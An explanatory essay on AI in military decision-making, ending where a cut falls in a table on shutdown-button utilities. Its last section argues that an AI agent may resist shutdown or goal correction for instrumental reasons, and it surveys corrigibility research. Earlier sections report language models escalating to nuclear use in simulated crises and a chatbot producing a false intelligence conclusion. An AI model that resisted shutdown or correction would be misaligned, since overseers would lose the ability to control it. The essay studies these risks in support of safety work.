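On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Malvisi (2026) recounts in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* that Petrov broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed strike. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The alert was false because the satellites had registered sunlight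 reflected off clouds as launches.

Petrov doubted the warning because he knew, independently of the warning system, roughly how the United States would start a nuclear war, and an attack with only five missiles did not fit. The same reasoning would not have helped him recognize the false alarm if the fault had shown 500 missiles, and it would have led him to doubt a real attack if the United States had fired five at the Soviet leadership. Some people credit him with saving the world, but his superiors might also have doubted the warning. The public account relies heavily on his memory because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret.

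The crews of American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile heading for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the battery had no working link to its headquarters and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. On 2 April, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

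The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even very rare errors were likely to kill someone.

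Petrov was in a better position to doubt his computer than the Patriot crews were, so their different decisions don't necessarily show that he had better judgment. If he had been wrong, ground radar would have picked up the missiles minutes later and other officers could still have responded, whereas a Patriot crew that wrongly waited would have been hit. The crews also had no independent picture of the sky to compare with the computer's. The Patriot cases, which are better documented than Petrov's because official inquiries published findings, show most clearly that a crew can have the power to refuse but little basis for using it.

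### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Early in the war, they said, an officer would spend about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the person was a man. As Keating notes, +972 reported that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", although the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

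The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would comply with the law and its own rules. The officers and the military disagree about both what the software produced and how carefully people reviewed it. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but no one outside the military has been able to compare them with its records.

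If the officers are right, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, where the system had marked a woman as a male fighter. It would miss a male civil defence worker whose habits resembled a militant's, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. +972 mentioned both as sources of error. Out of 100 names, ten might be wrong, and if nearly all ten were men, nearly all the errors would pass the check. Spending five minutes on each name would not have helped much unless the officer could see the evidence behind it.

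According to +972, Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender found because their superiors wanted a large number of targets, and many of the attacks then waited until the man had gone home. Lacey, writing in Small Wars Journal, makes it sound as if the machine set a deadline, saying that Lavender found targets so efficiently that commanders had "only 20 seconds" to decide. The Israeli officers could have taken an hour if their army had been willing to attack fewer people, whereas the Patriot crew had only a minute because they believed a missile was coming.

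### Why 342 strikes a day does not mean four minutes each

American planners used a different system, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven is decision-support software built by Palantir. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about it, described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", with dots that give coordinates and details of what is at each place. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven drew partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also helped choose the weapons.

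Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said early in the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a three-star commander usually approves it. The process applies whether or not AI proposed the target.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before Maven. Lacey reports over 13,000 strikes in 38 days, which is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes and 13 seconds. This rate does not show how much time each decision got.

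A single target can take more than one strike. An Israeli official told the Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or nearly two per target. If the American ratio was similar, 13,000 strikes would have needed far fewer than 13,000 decisions about what to hit. The pace also fell after the first day, when US forces hit 1,000 targets. Their total rose from 5,500 on 11 March to 11,000 at the end of the month, an average of 275 a day.

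More importantly, many people can review targets at once. If N people each work H hours a day and together review R targets a day, each target gets an average of NH/R person-hours. The figures below assume 342 targets a day and 12-hour shifts. The staff numbers are invented.

| People sharing the work | Average time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 21 minutes |
| 100 | 3.5 hours |

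The same rate could therefore come from a careless process, a careful one, or one that is careful at one stage and careless at the next. A hundred analysts might spend hours on each target, while the one commander who approves all the targets has two minutes for each. Whether two minutes is enough depends on what the analysts have already checked and whether the commander can see where they were unsure.

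People can also make much of the decision long before the strike. The United States had compiled targets over decades for a possible war with Iran, and the Israeli military said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building their lists. Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that reviewers normally check such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The first day may therefore have had the fastest bombing but not the fastest decisions. This doesn't apply to moving targets found during the war, which no one could have studied for years beforehand.

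To learn how much time each decision got, an investigator would need records of who opened each file, how long they kept it open, what they looked at and how often they rejected a proposal. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because if commanders rejected none of several thousand proposals, either the proposals were extraordinarily good or the commanders were not really checking them.

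Militaries can use the time that software saves to check targets or to find more of them. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says such systems are mainly used to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By late November, nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and few tanker crews dared to cross the Strait of Hormuz. American leaders had set the aims and approved the strikes, but had not got the outcome they wanted. Many leaders have had that experience without AI, so it is weak evidence against Maven. But it does show that leaders who control each strike may still have little control over the war.

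The extra speed has not clearly made strikes more accurate, either. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's targeting had reduced harm to civilians. A rise in deaths would not prove that AI was the cause, because it could reflect a heavier campaign. But it is a problem for advocates who promised that AI would make war more precise.

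### The school at Minab

The worst known error of the war happened on its first morning, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had once been inside the installation's perimeter, but Air Force Times reports that it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and used social media.

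An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but commanders never saw it. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst used a tool that was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

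The planners saw a record that labelled the building a military target. According to a military investigation's preliminary findings, reported by The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. They could have compared recent satellite images with older ones, or searched for the site online. They could also have asked for target vetting, an optional formal check of the intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone did. Two cruise missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media gave higher figures.

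People had years to find this mistake, so the speed of the war cannot fully explain it, though it may have contributed. The Washington Post's sources said that planners added hundreds of targets in the last weeks before the war, that the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts who maintain the records, and that older targets may not have been vetted again.

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike differ but do not necessarily conflict. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, and he argues that AI might have prevented the strike by noticing what they missed. Bloomberg, however, reported that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much, according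 to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

All of these accounts could be true. People let the record go out of date, the software turned it into a recommendation, and other people may have assumed that somebody had checked the recommendation. If so, they showed the kind of automation bias the experiments measured, but the original error was human. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that shows little about human control, because a person who sees only an incorrect label will usually approve the target.

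It also remains unknown whether the United States would have hit the school without Maven. A former official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Similar mistakes have happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. Maven may have made it easier to repeat the mistake by cutting work on target lists from hours to minutes, but nobody has shown that it did so at Minab.

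Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. Those cuts were a human decision about how much checking to fund. The targeting process at Minab involved at least two intelligence agencies or commands, a database that no one had fixed and a commander whose name is not public. This is hard to reconcile with the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who understands the system and expects to answer for it.

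The Pentagon's slowness has made the case harder to judge. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. The television station KEYT reported that Central Command received an independent investigation's findings in April and then wanted to look further into failures that went back years. Bloomberg's sources said in mid-October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had still not published the findings.

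### What the military changed

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its reviews of planned targets.

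These changes directly address what went wrong at Minab. A program that compared the target record with the school's website would have had a good chance of flagging the error. But Maven cannot correct the official databases itself, and the replacement for the oldest one is years behind schedule. The new warnings could also encourage automation bias, since an officer may look less closely at a building because Maven has not flagged it. The changes will help most if the military also measures how many errors get past both the software and the reviewers.

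### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error nearly triggered a U.S. intercept of a Chinese ship, but people caught the error before anyone was hurt. The report relies on four anonymous sources (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The conclusion was wrong, although CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

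The officers who received the report saw a familiar format, with no obvious sign of how weak the evidence was. They began preparing an interception. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation. One source said the incident "almost started a war". CNN did not establish how long the officers had, or what led officials to look again. The military did not respond to CNN's questions.

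The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeats the account from CNN's four sources, so it adds no new evidence. The claim about a war is also one person's opinion, and China might have answered a boarding with a protest instead.

People who think humans will stay in command can fairly cite this case. The officers had the authority to stop the operation, somebody used it, and the order reached the forces in time. The aircraft could turn round, unlike the admiral's boats. The officials also had more information than the Patriot crew, because they could check the report against the original intelligence.

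But the case supports the claim only for operations as slow as this one. Boarding a ship takes preparation, and each stage gives people another chance to think. If the same report had supplied the coordinates for a missile strike, the closer look might have come after the missile landed. The analyst was also a human in the loop and did not catch the error. A later human check did, but nobody has shown that this check was routine. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence services have no single standard for verifying information that AI generates.

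One success also does not show how often such checks succeed. A story like this one could occur whether officials catch 19 out of 20 errors of this kind or only one in 20. To tell which is closer to the truth, someone would have to review a sample of AI-assisted reports, including those that nobody questioned, and count the errors.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed before AI and often failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the source. That plausibly explains the ship incident. Before AI, a tired analyst could also have misread the cargo list, but would probably have had to write down the reasoning, and a colleague might have noticed the gap in it.

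### Ukraine's last few hundred metres

In all the cases so far, a person could still have refused until the weapon was on its way. Some weapons developed during the war in Ukraine can finish an attack after the operator has lost contact. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, and a small attack drone often loses its pilot's signal as it descends towards its target. Ukrainian companies have therefore developed terminal guidance, which lets the pilot find a target on the video feed and lock the software onto it. The drone then steers itself the rest of the way, even if the signal is lost.

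Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that automating this part of the flight could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are rough estimates, but even half that gain would explain why soldiers want the technology.

The pilot loses control, but only briefly. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour reaches its target in about 18 seconds. If a soldier surrenders during that time, or a civilian runs up to help someone, a pilot with no link cannot call the drone off. But a person saw this particular target and chose it moments earlier, which makes the drone semi-autonomous under the American directive. Its operator has far more control than the colonel whose munition searches a valley for hours.

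That would change if the drone also searched for its own target after losing the link. Lacey says Ukraine is pushing to hand as much of the war as possible to AI tools, but there is much less evidence of drones regularly choosing whom to attack than of terminal guidance.

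## Would the pressure of war push decisions from commanders to AI?

Ukraine's drone makers automated the final approach to get round jamming. This didn't require anyone to decide first that machines should run the war. Other forces could hand over more decisions in the same way, each time because the enemy had become faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this pressure in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He recalled Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if rivals built "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster.

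### The argument from speed

Lacey argues that the United States would have to match them. In Small Wars Journal, he forecasts that after 2030 AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any country that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. By his account, Maven made targeting five times faster, and adding Claude made it a further ten times faster. His forecast depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI performing every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects AGI by 2035, even after doubling the longest estimate he cites.

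Faster targeting does not by itself mean that people must be taken out of the decision, since people still approved the strikes on Iran. Lacey's argument also holds only if waiting for a person harms a force more than the person's judgment helps it. That is plausible for a warship under missile attack, but less so for a blockade or a landing that takes weeks to prepare. Scharre notes that warships have had an automatic mode for missile attacks since at least the 1980s, although crews have rarely used it in combat.

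AGI would strengthen Lacey's case, because an officer whose judgment was no better than the machine's would only add delay. But she would still be worth keeping in the decision if the machine's aims might differ from hers.

Scharre expects the change to take several decades. Armies have squads, companies and battalions, he says, because no human could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software could coordinate 10,000 drones at once, and human commanders might then be like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the plan but cannot intervene during play. Some Chinese scholars call the point where combat outpaces human control a "battlefield singularity".

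Unlike Lacey, Scharre thinks armed forces still have choices about how they use the technology, and he wants humans to control escalation. A government can tell an officer to defend herself but not to start a war, and trust her to work out what that means. He is not confident that AI would understand the consequences as well as she would.

### What stopped the crash of 2010

Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people can step in. He compares it to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

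According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one seller sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts in 13 minutes. The contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, fell 5 per cent in price in four and a half minutes, and trading algorithms made the fall worse.

At 2:45:28 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not complete any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction in which a falling price sets off standing sell orders and those sales push the price down further. After the pause, selling eased, more buyers came forward and the price steadied.

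Defense One (2015) contrasted the crash with Petrov's false alarm and argued that a person in the loop can act as a "human circuit breaker". But the circuit breaker that worked in 2010 was a program, and it acted before most people could have understood what was happening. It worked because every order passed through the exchange's computers, so the exchange could stop all the traders at once and nobody lost out by stopping. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the day's most absurd trades afterwards.

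Nobody can pause both armies in a war in this way. A state that pauses alone can be attacked while it holds its fire, and it cannot be sure that an enemy who seems to have paused really has. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it needs hours or days to agree on one, its permanent members can veto it, and it cannot cancel a missile strike. Scharre has made the same point since at least 2018, when he wrote in Foreign Policy that battlefields lack the market's fail-safes.

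The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants military leaders to learn from the financial regulators and build similar safeguards. A navy could, for example, have its defences stop after a set number of shots until an officer restarted them. That would contain a malfunction, but it could also leave the fleet undefended in a real attack, because a malfunction and an attack might both look like a sudden burst of targets. Rivals would find such limits easier to accept if they agreed in peacetime that both would adopt them.

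The comparison with the market also understates the room for human control, because traders' programs can send thousands of orders in a second, while ships and troops take hours or days to move. Two drone swarms might destroy each other before either government heard about it, but both governments could still decline to send more. A flash war is more plausible in cyberspace or between missile forces, or if the first few minutes destroyed something that a leader felt bound to avenge. AI Frontiers adds that rivals keep their military AI secret, so opposing systems will probably first meet in a real crisis, where nobody knows how they will interact.

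### When delegation pays

A simple game shows when a state would delegate. Two hostile states each choose whether to keep humans in control of their forces or delegate control to AI. If both keep humans in control, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one delegates, it gets 4 because it acts faster, and the other gets 1. If both delegate, their speed advantages cancel out and each gets 2, because the resulting war is faster and more destructive.

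Delegation can also cause accidents. Let c be the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Each state that delegates imposes this expected loss on each side, since an accident by either could drag both into a wider war. The table gives the result for the state making the choice.

| | Rival keeps humans | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans | 3 | 1 − c |
| Delegate | 4 − c | 2 − 2c |

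If the rival keeps humans, delegating changes the state's result by (4 − c) − 3 = 1 − c. If the rival delegates, the change is (2 − 2c) − (1 − c) = 1 − c. So whatever its rival does, the state does better by delegating when c is below 1 and by keeping humans when c is above 1.

When c is 0.2, both states delegate and each gets 1.6, though each would get 3 if both kept humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the best choice for itself and both end up worse off. When c is 1.5, both keep humans and each gets 3. Work's question therefore has a possible answer other than going faster, because when c is above 1, copying a reckless rival only adds a second source of accidents.

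Commanders can act only on their estimate of c. Suppose each side would lose 50 in an accident, so that c equals 1 when the chance of an accident is 2 per cent. Commanders would delegate if they put the chance at 1 per cent, but not if they put it at 3 per cent. They could hardly learn from exercises which figure was right, because, as Scharre points out, even a system that tests well may behave differently against a real enemy. If both sides believed the chance was 1 per cent, each would delegate and expect a result of 1. If the chance was really 6 per cent, c would be 3 and each would get −4 on average.

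These numbers make being slower a disadvantage but not a disaster. Lacey thinks the slower side will lose the war, so suppose that keeping humans against a rival that delegates is worth −10 instead of 1, before accidents. The state would then match a rival that delegated unless c was above 12. It would still keep humans against a rival that also kept them if c was above 1. If c is between 1 and 12, each state wants to do what the other does. Both can safely keep humans if they trust each other to do so, but a convincing rumour that one has delegated could lead both to delegate. A promise of restraint would be most useful in this range, if either side could check that the other was keeping it.

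AI Frontiers gives some reason to think that policymakers now see falling behind in AI as a total loss. That belief would push states to delegate decisions to AI even if it were false. Falling behind was not a total loss in the naval race between Britain and Germany, when Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912 but remained a serious rival.

The game also treats each state's accidents separately, whereas a flash war comes from two automated forces interacting. Under the original numbers, if accidents happened only when both states delegated and the expected loss was above 1, each state would want to be the only one to delegate. Each would have a reason to delegate first and make sure the other knew.

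### Would any government hand over nuclear launch?

An accident in nuclear war could destroy almost everything, so even a small chance of one should make c very large. AI Frontiers therefore argues that no government is likely to delegate the decision to launch. It also notes that leaders are confident in their own judgment, that an enemy could try to fool an AI system with false data, and that there are no records of nuclear wars for such a system to learn from. Chinese rules give only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

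AI Frontiers also argues that there is little military need for it. Armies want AI to find and strike moving targets quickly and repeatedly, but nuclear planners mostly choose large, fixed targets in advance. This is a good argument about selecting targets, but it doesn't cover the case where nobody is left alive to give the order.

In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a system that can transmit a launch order prepared in advance even if an attack has destroyed the high command. Russia reportedly still has it. Its sensors detect the light, tremors, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions. By most accounts, leaders must activate the system in a crisis, and a few officers in a protected bunker make the final decision. Outsiders cannot verify how much it would do by itself.

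Perimeter is a partial counterexample. Soviet leaders kept the decision while they could still make it, which fits the AI Frontiers claim about political leaders. But they arranged for a launch to go ahead without them if they were killed, since their confidence in their own judgment would then be no use. The arrangement may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is assured can wait to see whether a warning is real.

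The worst wars would give other governments the same motive, because their leaders would have good reason to fear being killed in a first strike. They might also want to make their threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

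A government can also automate parts of the process without delegating the launch decision. Scharre sees a legitimate case for using AI to detect attacks more reliably and give leaders more time, but he worries that a machine in Petrov's place would have followed its programming. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that a language model might reason about the five missiles as Petrov did. She may well be right about that case, but Petrov also distrusted the satellites because they were new, and he telephoned the radar crews, who saw nothing. A model could do as well only if it had similar reasons for doubt and another source to consult.

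AI could also influence a nuclear decision through advice alone. AI Frontiers says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, and the drone-strike game partly supports this, since confident participants were less likely to give way. But advice can arrive before a leader has formed a judgment, and AI Frontiers also notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear in a crisis. In the Cuban missile crisis, several of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. Advisers with only ten minutes would have little time to discard bad options suggested by a language model.

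### Nuclear crises played by language models

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in such crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

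The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000, with a tactical nuclear strike on a military target at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, including threats, and after only 18 per cent of those at 450 or above.

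No model chose any of the eight actions that gave ground, from a symbolic concession to surrender. On 45 occasions, though, a model chose to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which Payne counts as the status quo. Payne's statement that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal is therefore slightly too strong.

News reports often gave the result as 95 per cent, but did not always make clear what the figure counted. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses it for threats in the headline and also for tactical nuclear use in the text. Both figures come from Payne's paper, in which both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side crossed the line that Payne calls tactical use, also in 95 per cent.

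The 95 per cent figure therefore does count nuclear use, but Payne defines use loosely. Two of the actions above 450 are only threats, one to strike major cities and the other a final warning. Payne reports three occasions when a side threatened a strategic strike in a game that had not yet crossed the line into nuclear use. If those were three separate games and nobody fired later, only 17 games actually involved nuclear use.

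The percentage also refers to games, not decisions. AI Frontiers writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, which makes them sound much more aggressive than they were. Payne counts 28 choices at 450 or above before the last turn of a game. Even if each side had made another such choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 658 choices, or roughly one in nine.

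All-out nuclear attacks were rarer still. Gemini deliberately chose one, and GPT-5.2 carried out two without choosing them, because the simulation sometimes escalated an action by one to three steps to imitate accidents.

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and territory decided most games. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring did not penalize civilian deaths. In some scenarios, players were told that a leader who backed down would lose allies, and in one, that whoever struck first would probably survive. A player trying to win such a game has good reason to escalate, so the results are poor evidence of how often the same models would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government.

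The effect of deadlines is more informative. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached 450 in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one of the games with a deadline, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that it was losing and had "no future turn to recover". Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline could give very different advice to a government that is losing a war and running out of time.

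### A larger test with less nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues), published in August 2026, found much more restraint. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

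Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

The results of the two studies differ partly because one counted decisions and the other counted games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one. That is still far short of 20 out of 21, and the rest of the gap probably comes from the design. Payne's models had to beat an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and kept no score. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its behaviour depends heavily on the situation.

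Smaller changes also affected the models' answers. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real positions and policies. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but made no significant difference for five of the eight models.

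The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

### From a game to real advice

Neither study compared the models with people. The blogger skyresearch makes this objection to Payne's work in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a post that also insinuates political motives, and points to an older study that included 214 human experts. In that 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security specialists in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, the models could be more aggressive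 than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options and the models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Payne's games alone don't show whether human players under the same rules would have been more restrained.

Playing a leader also differs from advising one. Payne told one side's model that it was a cunning, dramatic leader with a high tolerance for risk, so some of what it wrote may have been acting. A model advising a real president would have different instructions, access to intelligence, and people who could question its reasoning. The benchmark is closer to that job, but its fixed options didn't include asking for more information, consulting allies or messaging the enemy privately, any of which a sensible adviser might suggest first.

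Games like these can still reveal faults that a government should look for before it relies on a model. A staff officer might mention a deadline without realising that it could change the advice. She might ask a question once and receive a confident argument for a nuclear threat, when the same model would have argued against it on another run. Asking several times would quickly expose the disagreement, but she would still not know which answer was right.

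To measure how much the advice matters, researchers would have to compare the decisions officers make in the same simulated crisis with and without a model's recommendations. Jensen and colleagues call for this kind of research. The participants should include people who have to decide within ten minutes.

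## Why might an AI system resist being stopped or redirected?

The admiral could not recall her boats because the enemy had jammed her radio, not because the boats blocked her order. A more capable system might have a reason to block such an order, even if nobody had built it to protect itself.

Suppose an AI agent runs a navy's supply ships, and its goal is to deliver as much fuel as possible. It can't deliver fuel once somebody switches it off, so staying on serves the goal, even if the agent has no survival instinct. The same would be true if its goal were to win battles or cure diseases. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Philosophers call staying on an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning that it helps with a wide range of final goals.

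An agent has a similar reason to resist a change of goal. If the navy decided to ration fuel and tried to reprogram the agent, the ships would deliver less, a bad result by the agent's present goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that this holds even if the agent understands that its makers meant to give it a different goal. It might then do as they wished only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.

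Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, so nobody can predict whether the agent will resist shutdown without knowing how it weighs them. An agent also has some reason to let people prevent a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would frustrate many goals.

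Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that resistance is likely in situations an agent never met in training. They assumed that every goal consistent with good behaviour in training is equally likely. Shutting down is one option among many, so most of those goals favour something else. Thorstad replies that current systems generalise much better than this, and that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to the assumption of equal likelihood, but the basic argument is still a reason to expect some pressure towards resistance. It does not show that the pressure will be strong enough to make a system resist.

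### Making a machine indifferent to its switch

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, redirection and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. Soares and colleagues set four requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

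To study the problem in miniature, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises its expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They looked for a utility function that would meet five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
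- It builds new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for its mission if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The second reward is hard to choose. Suppose the mission is worth 100 and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 20 of the mission's value to either cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

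| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay 20 to block it | Pay 20 to provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 73 | 17 |
| 200 | 150 | 92 | 188 |
| Equal to the expected value of carrying on | 100 | 80 | 80 |

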